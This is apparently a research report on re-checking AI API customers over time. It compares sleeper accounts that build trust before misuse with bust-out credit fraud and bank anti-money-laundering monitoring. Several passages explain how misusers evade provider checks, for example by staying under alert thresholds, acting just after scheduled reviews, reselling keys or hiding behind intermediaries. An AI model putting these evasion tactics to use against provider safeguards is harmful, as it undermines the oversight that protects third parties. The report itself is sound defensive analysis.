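# Re-checking AI API Customers Over Time: Accounts That Build Trust Before Misuse

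## API customers and the ways a trusted account turns to misuse

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models in two main ways. A person can type into a chat application, or a computer program can send requests directly to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. An API customer is a person or organisation that sends requests through the API, often on behalf of its own users. Examples include a law firm that runs contracts through a model and a start-up whose app passes its users' questions to a model and shows them the answers.

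Providers check the identity of some API customers when they join, and over time they give customers in good standing more freedom. A customer can therefore behave acceptably until the provider trusts it, then use the model for something the provider forbids, such as preparing a cyberattack. A sleeper account is one that someone runs this way on purpose. It resembles bust-out fraud in lending, where a borrower builds a good repayment record to get more credit and then borrows to the limit with no intention of repaying. The provider's main response is re-vetting, which means reassessing whether an existing customer should keep its access.

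### What an API account consists of

The organisation is the top level of the account and pays the bills. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes the level below it, which consists of projects. These are separate workspaces, up to 2,000 by default, each with its own members, spending limits and permitted models. Whoever creates a project enters a name, a description and a website, so the provider has at least a short statement of purpose.

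Programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret string of characters that they send with each request. A key can belong to an employee or to a service account, which represents software rather than a person. A key is weak proof of identity because it shows only that the sender has it, not how the sender got it.

According to Google's *Billing* guide, Google sets usage tiers for a whole billing account, and every project and key under that account inherits them. A new key under an old account therefore starts at that account's tier.

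The provider may also not know the customer's own end users at all. As a partial remedy, OpenAI recommends but does not require safety identifiers, codes that the customer attaches to each request and that stay the same for the same end user. In its *Safety best practices* guide, OpenAI tells customers to hash (scramble) the username or email address, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. Some requests also pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers' models. OpenRouter warns its customers that requests without a user identifier all share one identity when they reach the provider.

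A provider can know very little about the people behind its traffic, as an episode in June 2026 showed. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* that Anthropic could not apply the nationality rule at that moment. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned about two weeks later. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and Anthropic acted on it the same day, so the case is evidence that a provider may be unable to separate users by nationality at a few hours' notice. Anthropic might have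 managed it with months to prepare.

### What a good record buys

Higher limits are the most common reward, and they mostly come automatically. Google raises a customer's monthly cap from $250 to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first successful payment. After $1,000 and 30 days, the cap rises to between $20,000 and $100,000, or more. OpenAI moves an organisation up as its total credit purchases pass set thresholds. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists standard monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three main tiers, and Anthropic assigns customers to these tiers by "usage history and account standing". It may hold newcomers in a lower Evaluation tier while they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

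These rules reward payment and time. A payment record is good evidence that a customer can pay but poor evidence of what the customer intends, because someone planning misuse pays the same bills. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast traffic can grow, whatever the customer's tier. Anthropic's version lets an organisation go only a step above its recent peak each minute, and the allowance shrinks after a period of low use. These limits slow any sudden surge, honest or not, but they respond only to volume.

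A customer can also get fewer refusals. Models refuse many requests in fields such as hacking and biology, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker, but a trusted-access programme gives approved customers capabilities or latitude that others do not get. The third benefit is privacy. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, so it cannot review them if it later becomes suspicious.

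A customer with a higher usage tier, approval for security work and zero data retention (ZDR) could send more requests, meet fewer refusals and leave fewer records. OpenAI partly separates these privileges. A higher tier does not open every model, and approval under Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, does not include ZDR, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page. The basic approval also covers only a specific person or service, using a specific model within a specific organisation and project. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It said this came with "real costs for us with customers".

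Entry checks are not enough on their own. They establish who the customer was on one day, who owned it, and what it said it wanted. A year later the owners may have sold, an employee may have leaked a key, or the product may have a hundred times as many users, and the original file will still look correct. A sleeper account's file may be accurate in every detail except intention, which no document can prove. Entry checks still have some value because they give the provider someone to hold responsible and make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name.

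### Five routes from good standing to misuse

When a trusted account turns to misuse, the change may be in who controls it, what it is used for, or its traffic. A re-check that examines the wrong one will find nothing.

When a customer deliberately builds trust before misuse, the person and their hidden purpose stay the same throughout. Only the traffic changes when the misuse begins. Asking for identity documents again produces the same documents. Comparing the traffic with the account's baseline, a record of its normal behaviour, or with its declared purpose could reveal the change. Step-up verification, which means asking an existing customer for further proof when risk rises or they request more access, also suits this case because the scheme depends on obtaining more access. If the customer has ZDR, though, the provider must compare patterns of use without the stored content.

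An honest customer can also change aims. A security firm might take on less scrupulous clients, or a company might change hands. An entry check could not have caught this because the customer was still honest then. A periodic review can find new owners or a purpose that no longer fits the business. Comparison with the baseline can reveal behavioural drift, a lasting change in how the customer uses the service. But customers also launch products, switch models and win large contracts, and each of these can alter traffic as much as a change of aims does.

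In an account takeover, a different person gains control while the account's paperwork stays the same. The traffic can change sharply. In a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike and reported by Business Standard, nearly 200,000 API requests went through a compromised account in an initial two-minute burst, before throttling slowed them. The requests varied in size and were spread over several models and regions, and many seemed to come from the attacker's customers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage they had never authorised, and an organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. Okta, the identity-security company where Kirk works, also reports that a stolen key cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits.

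An event-triggered review, which is set off by a particular change or alert, suits account takeover well. The real account holder also has a reason to help the provider, because they do not want to pay for the thief's usage. Okta reports that some AI providers already log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they detect such abuse. But these are cases of theft for resale, which involves heavy usage and is exposed by a large bill, so they are weak evidence about a thief who wants the model for one small, dangerous task.

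When a holder sells or shares an account, the provider can no longer rely on the holder's help. The person using it changes, perhaps to hundreds of people, and the holder will confirm that everything is in order. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in "shadow APIs", which offer discounted access to leading models without geographical restrictions, although official terms of service prohibit reselling keys. Much of the demand exists because providers do not sell in some countries and their prices are too high for many students and individual researchers. Resale therefore doesn't imply that the buyers mean harm, but the provider no longer knows who they are. A repeated identity check can catch an outright sale if the new user cannot pass as the old one. It does little against sharing, because the original holder is still there to pass it. Traffic is the better clue,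 for instance when a small firm's account suddenly carries unrelated work from many regions.

Re-vetting a customer, such as the start-up behind an app, will not reveal misuse by its end users, because the customer's own identity and purpose have not changed. The provider needs to re-check individual users, which requires safety identifiers that are only as reliable as the customer supplying them. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, if an organisation sends no identifiers and suspicious activity passes a threshold, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the defence depends partly on the customer's own vetting.

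Real cases mix these routes. The account in the CrowdStrike case was stolen, and access to it was resold to many unknown end users. A provider that sees a surge does not know at first which route is behind it, and the right response depends on the route. Closing the account punishes the customer if the account was taken over, while a warning email gives the operator of a sleeper account time to finish.

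### Base rate, false-positive rate and precision

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are misusing the service. A check's false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the service.

When misuse is rare, a check with a low false-positive rate can still flag more honest accounts than guilty ones, because honest accounts are so much more numerous. OpenAI, for example, expects its cybersecurity safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic" and accepts that they will occasionally flag legitimate security work. If so, the average customer is unlikely to be flagged, but the share of flagged customers who have done anything wrong is still unknown.

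### How customer checks came to AI

The model for checking AI customers comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and, for a company, who owns it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the fullest early proposal to apply these checks to AI. It covered compute, the processing power that developers need to train a model, which many rent from cloud companies. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were.

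Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require such checks above a threshold of total computing operations, set at first around the number used to train models like GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached it at the time. The cloud provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), record what the computing power was for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

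Under the proposal, cloud providers would also keep monitoring customers after accepting them. They would watch for purchases beyond the scope of the stated project, or patterns that did not fit it, such as signs of training from a customer that had claimed only to run a finished model. They could detect these from chip-hours and the way the chips were networked, without reading the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim conceded that a stated purpose is hard to verify, and expected some customers to split large projects into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers had done with cash deposits.

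All of this concerned compute rather than model use, and Egan and Heim put inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, outside the scope of their paper. This matters for API customers because training a leading model takes an enormous and visible amount of computing power, while a harmful API request may be no larger than a harmless one and has to be identified by its content.

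Others have applied the idea to model access. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two schemes, one in which cloud companies check developers and another in which AI companies check the users of models with dangerous capabilities. It names cost and privacy as the main drawbacks of checking users, with privacy a concern because people confide so much in these systems. When OpenAI introduced verification for API organisations in 2025, a consultant quoted by IT Brew (2025) compared it to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests bank-style vetting for users of models with dual-use capabilities, which can be used for harm as readily as for good.

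Most of this work focuses on whom to admit. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better access than attackers. Applicants would pass KYC-style due diligence, possibly including background checks on named staff, and then log in through secure methods such as hardware keys. Repeated secure logins guard against account takeover, but they cannot detect a change in the customer's aims. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) comes closer to re-vetting. In its design for biological AI tools, research institutions vouch for their scientists, software screens the outputs, and a further layer of monitoring looks for behaviour that does not fit the user's declared research purpose.

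US rules have mostly governed compute. A rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) requires the receiving company to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect that November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, even when a data centre switches to such customers after the chips have arrived. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an earlier judgement that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with privacy regulation. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an exception to the focus on compute because it governed who could use a finished model,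 and Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out.

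## Bust-out fraud: how the scheme works and how lenders look for it

Lenders faced their own version of the sleeper account, the bust-out, long before AI companies did.

### The stages of a bust-out

To start a bust-out, a fraudster needs an identity to borrow under. Some use their own name, so an identity check correctly confirms who they are when they apply. Others steal a real person's identity, but the victim tends to notice strange charges and complain, which leaves the thief little time to build a credit record.

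A synthetic identity gives the fraudster more time. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, quotes the US Federal Reserve's definition of a synthetic identity as a combination of personal information used "to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes "Sam", a 30-year-old copywriter with an invented name and date of birth, a post-office box as an address, and the real Social Security number of a five-year-old. The child will not apply for credit for years, so nobody is likely to complain.

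A new identity has no credit record, and the first lender usually turns it down. But a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, opens a file in response to the application, and that file then serves as evidence that the person exists. Once a lender approves a small line of credit, the fraudster makes small purchases and pays them off. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) calls such accounts "sleeper" accounts and reports that fraudsters nurture them for months and sometimes years. Some fraudsters build credit faster by becoming an authorised user on another person's card, which passes part of the cardholder's good record to them.

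Credit limits rise with the credit score. A lender's automated marketing campaign can even send a pre-approved offer to a synthetic identity with a high score.

At the end the fraudster uses all the credit, often on cash advances or on goods that hold their value, such as electronics and gold, then disappears. The loss can exceed the credit limit. In the Federal Reserve's example, a fraudster who owes $20,000 on a credit line pays it off from a fake bank account, and the lender makes the $20,000 available again before the payment has cleared. By the time the payment bounces, the fraudster has taken $40,000 in total.

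### Why lenders book the loss as bad debt

A customer who stops paying may be committing fraud or may have lost a job, and the two accounts look much the same to the lender. The difference is whether the customer meant to repay, which payment records don't show. The account therefore goes to the collections team, which may discover the fraud only when it cannot find a real person to pay. Some lenders stop there because further investigation would cost too much. Lenders also define fraud differently, so one may record as fraud a loss that another would record as a credit loss.

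Synthetic identities make bust-out fraud harder to catch because no real cardholder exists to report it. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) notes that this kind of fraud lacks the usual reporting paths and takes longer to discover.

A lender that records a bust-out as fraud can search for other accounts with the same address or Social Security number. If it records the loss as ordinary bad debt, the credit bureaus remove the delinquency after seven years, and the fraudster can try the same identity again. Mislabelling also makes later bust-outs harder to detect, because a statistical model trained on past accounts will treat the mislabelled ones as honest defaults.

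They also make the problem hard to measure. FICO's *Key Considerations to Manage Bust-Out Fraud and Check Kiting*, a page from a company that sells credit scores and fraud software, cites analysts who attribute 10% to 15% of banks' unsecured bad debt to bust-outs. The consultancy Auriemma estimated that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, up to 20% of all credit losses, with an average of more than $15,000 per case. The two estimates overlap because many bust-outs use synthetic identities, though some use real ones. A later estimate of lenders' exposure to synthetic identities is $3.2 billion in mid-2024. *Distance from the Truth* cautions that this figure measures outstanding balances on accounts that a vendor's model flags as synthetic. Some of those balances may still be repaid, and some of the accounts may not be fraudulent.

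### The New Jersey ring

In February 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a bust-out scheme that they said involved more than 7,000 false identities, over 25,000 fraudulent credit cards and more than 1,800 mailing addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*). Prosecutors described three steps: "make up" an identity, "pump up" its credit, and "run up" large loans that nobody would repay.

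The ring waited for good records to accumulate, but it also created dozens of sham companies that sent the credit bureaus false information about the credit of supposed owners and employees. The same companies obtained card terminals and used them to charge the fraudulent cards. Several jewellery shops also ran sham transactions and split the proceeds. The firms that processed these card payments noticed fraud and closed accounts, but this achieved little because the ring set up new companies and applied for new terminals.

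Confirmed losses passed $200 million, or about $8,000 per card. The ring had spent millions of dollars on its addresses and on credit reports for its invented people. The Federal Reserve says that the scheme ran for ten years and that some industry experts speculate the true loss was close to $1 billion. The last of the 22 defendants were sentenced in January 2018. One, who had helped obtain cards, got six months in prison and another got a year, according to *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

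The case is good evidence that a ring can keep thousands of sleeper accounts going for years. It doesn't show how often lenders catch such rings, because uncaught rings leave no court records.

### What lenders watch

Details shared by several accounts are the most useful early clue, because one person can invent many names but will often reuse a phone, a device or an address. Barta's *Detect and prevent banking application fraud* describes work by the software company SAS for a bank in the Asia-Pacific region. The analysis found 2,500 contact phone numbers that led to the bank branch where the application was made, and 1,500 more that led to a meat-processing plant. SAS says the bank found four times as much application fraud as before, though SAS is describing its own product.

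Lenders also look for records that suggest a person is real, such as a driving licence, a voter registration or home ownership. A TransUnion executive quoted in Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data in Uncovering $3.3B Synthetic Identity Threat* says that these "alone cannot confirm authenticity". Their absence doesn't prove fraud either. A six-month credit file looks odd for a 40-year-old, but the Federal Reserve warns that immigrants and people who recently left prison can also have short files.

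The build-up stage is the hardest to detect because the account is in good standing. Barta suggests checking whether one bank account pays the bills of several seemingly unrelated cardholders, and whether the customer or the bank is initiating the limit increases. *Systems and methods for detecting bust out fraud using credit data*, a patent from the credit bureau Experian, treats requests for a higher limit, requests to add authorised users and frequent balance inquiries as signs of fraudulent intent. Honest customers also do all of these things, so each sign is weak on its own.

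Stronger signals appear just before the scheme ends. A customer who has used a small part of the credit limit for a year suddenly uses most of it, or makes several large purchases soon after the lender raises the limit. A payment arrives by cheque when all the earlier ones were made online. Then payments bounce and the customer's phone number stops working. At that point the lender has days or weeks to act, and some of the money may already be gone.

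A single lender can miss even these signs if the borrower spreads the scheme over several lenders. The Experian patent gives the example of a department store whose records show only how each customer uses the store's card. A credit bureau can see that the same person has applied for many new accounts in a short time and is close to the limit on most of them. In the patent's design, the store sends the bureau a list of its existing customers, and the bureau returns a score for each so the store can investigate the riskiest.

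### How well detection works

Measured results are scarce, and most come from companies that sell detection tools. One of these companies, ID Analytics, produced the best-known figure, estimating that traditional fraud models miss 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. A poor result is plausible because those models are designed to detect stolen identities. But ID Analytics decided which applicants counted as synthetic, and if it wrongly included some real people, the models' failure to flag them was correct.

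A TransUnion figure has a similar weakness. Lenders write off fewer than 30% of the accounts that TransUnion considers likely synthetics, and the Federal Reserve infers that the rest are behaving like normal customers for the time being. Some probably are sleepers, but others may belong to real people whom TransUnion has wrongly flagged, or to people who use a false identity and do repay.

The Federal Reserve's *Machine Learning*, a collection of industry success stories, describes a credit union that lost $420,000 to a ring that took out car loans under synthetic identities. The credit union noticed the fraud only when the payments fell due. In product testing, a new system would have caught an estimated 75% of the fraudulent applications. However, the test used a fraud the credit union already knew about, and the collection doesn't report how many honest applicants the system would have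 flagged.

FICO's result is more useful because it includes the burden on customers. Its advisers designed two rules for a mid-sized US bank that would hold suspicious payments for up to five days before restoring the customer's credit, based on a behaviour score, the age of the account, and its history of late and bounced payments. The cautious rule would hold 1.4% of all incoming payments and avoid 25.8% of bad payments by value. The stricter rule would hold 6.1% and avoid 53.7%, so the bank would delay more than four times as many payments to stop about twice as much bad money. These are a vendor's forecasts, and some bounced payments come from honest people who are short of cash, so the figures do not give a detection rate for bust-out fraud.

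The Experian patent mentions models that detect 35%, 60% or 78% of bust-outs, some of them six to eight weeks before the borrower abandons the account. These numbers are what an inventor might configure a model to achieve, not test results. Public evidence therefore supports the claim that lenders can detect some bust-outs in advance, but it does not establish what share.

### When waiting pays

A fraudster must choose between using the access they have now and waiting for more. Let V(T) be the value of the access after T months, λ the monthly chance that the lender catches the account, and c the monthly cost of keeping it going, which the fraudster commits in advance. The expected value of waiting T months is then:

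V(T)e^(−λT) − cT

The term e^(−λT) is the chance that the account survives T months without being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the access is worth 10 now or 100 after 12 months, and that upkeep costs 2 a month. If the monthly risk of being caught is 5%, the account has a 55% chance of lasting the year, so waiting is worth about 55 minus 24 in upkeep, or 31, compared with 10 now. If the risk is 15%, the chance of survival falls to 17%, and waiting loses money because the expected 17 doesn't cover the upkeep.

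| Monthly risk of being caught | Value of access after 12 months | Chance of lasting 12 months | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 55% | about 31 | Wait |
| 9% | 100 | 34% | about 10 | Roughly even |
| 15% | 100 | 17% | about −7.5 | Act now |
| 5% | 30 | 55% | about −7.5 | Act now |

The lender can therefore discourage waiting without catching anyone. Cutting the reward for a year's good behaviour from 100 to 30 discourages a fraudster as much as tripling the risk of being caught, but it also holds back every honest customer. The assumption about costs matters less. If a fraudster could stop paying as soon as the lender caught the account, waiting would be worth about 37 at a 5% risk and 5 at a 15% risk, and the fraudster's choice at each risk would stay the same.

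If maintaining the account costs nothing, a fraudster gains by waiting as long as the credit limit's monthly percentage growth exceeds the chance of being caught that month. Once the limit stops rising, waiting longer only adds risk. This is one reason for lenders to watch accounts closely after a limit increase.

The weak point of the formula is λ. A ring with thousands of invented people risks being caught during the waiting period, because its accounts share addresses and devices. Someone who borrows under their own name and repays on time has not yet done anything a lender could catch, so λ may be close to zero for them. The lender can control how fast that person's access grows and how quickly it reacts at the end, but it has little chance of finding them earlier.

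Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied a similar choice, which they compare to deciding when to use a double agent. A government has a secret way into a rival's computers, and using it may expose it. They call the chance that the secret survives another period unused "Persistence", and the chance that it survives being used "Stealth". The stakes vary from one period to the next, like the roll of a die in their simplest example, rather than growing with age as a credit limit does. In that example, the government should act at once, whatever the roll, if Persistence is 10%, but wait for a four or higher if it is 100%.

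Waiting is the better choice in their model when Persistence is high, Stealth is low and the largest stakes are rare. If the stakes are constant, as they are for a criminal with stolen card details, it is best to start immediately and continue for as long as possible. By the same logic, someone who wants to send spam through an AI model every day gains little from a sleeper account. Someone who has one large goal and expects to lose the account as soon as they act has more reason to wait.

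In the economic model in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one party doesn't know the other's motives and can judge only by actions. The other party benefits from building a reputation through useful service and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that partners who are unsure of each other generally do best to start with low stakes and raise them over time, which quickly separates good partners from bad ones. Rising credit limits follow the same pattern. They weed out borrowers who would default on a small loan, but if limits rise as steeply as in the first row of the table, a dishonest borrower does better to repay the small loans and wait for the large one.

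### Where the comparison with AI misuse breaks down

The incentive to wait applies to AI only where trust gives the person something they need. If a new API customer can already get the harmful help, V(T) is flat and there is no reason to wait. A sleeper account makes sense for someone who needs fewer refusals, zero data retention or a very large volume of requests. The wait for more volume can be short. Google's first increase takes only three days, which leaves very little time to catch anyone. The upkeep may even be negative, since a real business can profit from its API account while it waits.

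A lender knows roughly how much it can lose on any one account, even though a bounced payment may double the amount, and can weigh that loss against the cost of checking. An AI provider has no comparable figure, because a spending cap limits how many requests a customer can send, but the harm depends on what the customer does with the answers. A lender also loses its own money, which gives it a direct reason to look for the cause, whereas much of the harm from AI misuse falls on people other than the provider.

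The late signals of a bust-out appear because the fraudster uses all the available credit to get as much money as possible. Someone who misuses an AI model may need only a few answers, so their total usage might not change. API providers also have no equivalent of a credit bureau that holds each customer's history across the industry, so a customer who spreads requests over several providers may look normal to each of them.

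The most serious difference is that a customer who misuses an AI model can keep paying the bill. A bust-out may fool the lender for years, but it eventually ends in a default, and somebody has to account for the missing money. An account used for AI misuse stays in the records as a good one unless the provider's monitoring, a victim or the police uncover the misuse.

This leaves AI providers with few confirmed cases to learn from. The Experian patent describes training a model on 100 to 5,000 known bust-out accounts and a much larger number of honest ones. Even in finance, newer companies often lack the historical data they need to define a bust-out, according to FICO's *What Is First-Party Fraud?* Their own defaults should supply that data in time. Lenders can also review and reclassify old bad debts, and the Federal Reserve reports that some have found synthetic identities this way. An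 AI provider has no backlog of unpaid accounts to review. Most of the cases it can confirm are ones its existing checks found, so a detector trained on them may miss the same accounts those checks missed.

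## How banks monitor and re-check customers under anti-money-laundering rules

A money launderer passes the proceeds of crime through bank accounts until they look like ordinary income. The launderer pays the bank's fees and leaves no debt, so the bank has no default to alert it and may even profit from the account. An AI provider is in much the same position when a customer misuses a model and pays the bill. Governments require banks to check customers when they open an account and for as long as it stays open, rather than relying on the banks' own interest in finding launderers.

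### What the law requires

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations countries put into their own laws. Under Recommendation 10, FATF (2012) expects a bank to identify each customer from independent documents, identify the beneficial owners, and understand what the customer wants the account for. The bank must then carry out ongoing monitoring by checking, throughout the relationship, that transactions fit what it knows of the customer and the customer's business. Monitoring is the duty most likely to expose a sleeper account held under a real name.

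FATF sets no fixed schedule for re-checking existing customers, but says banks should do so "on the basis of materiality and risk" and "at appropriate times". Its interpretive note, reproduced by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, in *Recommendation 10*, lets a bank rely on an earlier identity check unless it has reason to doubt it. A material change in how the customer runs the account is reason enough if it doesn't fit the customer's business profile.

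The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, issued the US version, *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions*, in 2016. The rule requires banks to build a risk profile from what they learn when a customer opens an account, and to use that profile as a "baseline" for judging later activity. If normal monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk, the bank must update its information. FinCEN's examples include cross-border transfers for no apparent reason, a large unexplained change in volume, and signs of a new owner. The requirement is "event-driven", so banks have no general duty to update their files continuously or on a schedule.

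The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, sets stricter time limits. Under Article 26, how often a bank must update a customer's information depends on the customer's risk. According to Didit, a company that sells identity checks, the longest allowed interval is one year for higher-risk customers and five years for everyone else. The limits matter most for business customers because, as Didit points out, a shareholder register can go out of date, unlike a date of birth. Article 26 also requires a review when a customer's relevant circumstances change. Banks will get more detail from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which opened a consultation on draft guidelines in mid-2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026).

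### One business customer from entry to exit

When a hypothetical American company that imports ceramic tiles opens an account, the bank records who owns the company and that it expects to receive about $80,000 a month from local builders and pay two suppliers in Italy. Under the US rule, the bank may accept the company's own statement about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. Law enforcement has told FinCEN that even a false statement can help show unlawful intent and produce leads.

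The bank then gives the company a risk rating. FATF's examples of higher risk include businesses that handle a lot of cash, ownership structures too complex for the business, and customers who live abroad. A company listed on a stock exchange is usually lower risk. The tile importer gets a medium rating. US banks commonly use such ratings, but the 2016 rule does not require them to.

For fourteen months, activity on the account is as expected. In the fifteenth, $400,000 arrives from firms with no connection to construction, and the company sends most of it within a day to a country where it has no supplier. The bank's software compares this with the expected $80,000 and raises an alert. An analyst checks the file and earlier months for an ordinary explanation. Analysts close many alerts at this stage and record the reason.

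This one doesn't, so the analyst asks the company for invoices and contracts. If the company can prove it has won a large hotel project, the bank raises the expected monthly amount, and the new pattern becomes part of the baseline. That is fair to a growing business, but it also lets a patient launderer raise the baseline with a plausible story and wait again.

If the answers are instead vague, and the analyst discovers that someone bought the company three months earlier, the bank raises the rating to high. For such customers, FATF suggests measures such as asking about the source of their money, updating their records more often, checking more of their transactions, and getting senior management to approve continuing the relationship.

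If a bank suspects that money comes from crime, FATF's Recommendation 20 requires it to report promptly to the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects such reports. In the United States, that agency is FinCEN, and banks file suspicious activity reports with it. The bank must not "tip off" the customer by telling them about the report. If it reasonably believes that even routine questions would alert the customer, FATF says it may skip them and file the report straight away.

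Banks decide separately whether to close an account. FATF requires a bank to end the relationship when it cannot complete its due diligence, for example because the company refuses to say who owns it. In other cases, the bank can file a report and keep the account open. If it closes the account, it may say why, within limits that US regulators set out in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The bank may tell the tile company that it is closing the account over suspected fraud and discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions. It may not reveal that a report exists, though the regulators accept that a customer who knows the rules might guess that one does.

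### Periodic, event-triggered and perpetual review

The tile importer's review began with an alert, but a scheduled date or a change in outside data could also have started it. Many banks review high-risk customers every year and other customers every three to five years. Under an approach the industry calls "perpetual KYC", a bank's software monitors sources such as company registers, sanctions lists and news reports, and opens a review when an entry about a customer changes. Perpetual KYC might have detected the sale of the tile company in the month it happened.

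| Kind of review | What starts it | US rule | EU regulation | What it could notice in a sleeper account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | A fixed date | No general duty | Duty, at least every one or five years depending on risk | Little, unless the reviewer also studies recent activity |
| Event-triggered | An alert or a known change | Duty | Duty | The change in activity, once misuse begins |
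| Perpetual KYC | A change in outside data | No duty | No duty, and no exemption from the time limits | Nothing, if owners and paperwork stay the same |

US banks have no general legal duty to review every customer on a schedule. Those that do are following custom or their own written policy. Practice varied widely before the 2016 rule. Some firms told FinCEN that they collected ownership details from every business customer, while others did so only for certain categories or after a triggering event.

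Perpetual KYC depends on the quality of the data banks monitor, and one US source of that data has shrunk. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank that wants to know whether a US company has changed hands must rely more on the company itself, commercial databases and the account's activity.

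Scheduled reviews find slow changes that never trigger an alert, such as a business gradually moving into a new trade over three years, but a customer who knows the schedule can act just after a review. Event-triggered reviews respond faster, but someone has to choose the events in advance, and a sleeper account that stays under the alert threshold will not trigger a review.

### The US reform of 2026

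US regulators are trying to shift banks' attention from routine checks to the customers who pose the most risk. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes that would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running that programme. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. All of these were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the final rules would take effect twelve months after it issues them, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not bind banks until December 2027.

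FinCEN has also dropped a requirement in its 2016 rule that banks identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. An order lifted the requirement earlier in 2026, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports, and on 17 November FinCEN proposed to make the change permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that repeated collection has little value and causes a lot of friction. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The proposal covers only the checks on owners, so banks would still have to monitor transactions.

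Other parts of the same proposal are more contested. It would confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, and would stop banks from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine how banks justified such questions. Any power to re-check customers can serve purposes beyond the original one, and an AI provider that collects more information about its customers would face the same risk.

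None of this shows how often monitoring catches a customer who behaved well at first. FinCEN could not quantify the benefits of its 2016 rule, so it calculated that the rule would cover its costs if it reduced illicit activity by 0.6%, and said it believed the reduction would be larger. In its April 2026 summary, it also acknowledged that the existing programme rules contain no standard for effectiveness. AI providers can therefore learn from banks' long experience of organising re-checks, but the evidence that those re-checks work is much weaker.

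### What an AI provider can borrow

The most useful idea is to compare a customer's activity with its declared purpose. A bank can do this easily because it records the purpose partly in numbers, such as $80,000 a month from builders. An API customer's purpose is often a sentence, such as "a chatbot for a travel agency", which the provider must turn into specific expectations before comparing it with traffic. These might include a range for monthly volume, the countries the agency's users come from, and questions about hotels and flights. A sudden run of requests about software vulnerabilities would then stand out even if total volume stayed the same. As in banking, a false declaration would also give the provider a clear reason to act without having to prove what the customer intended.

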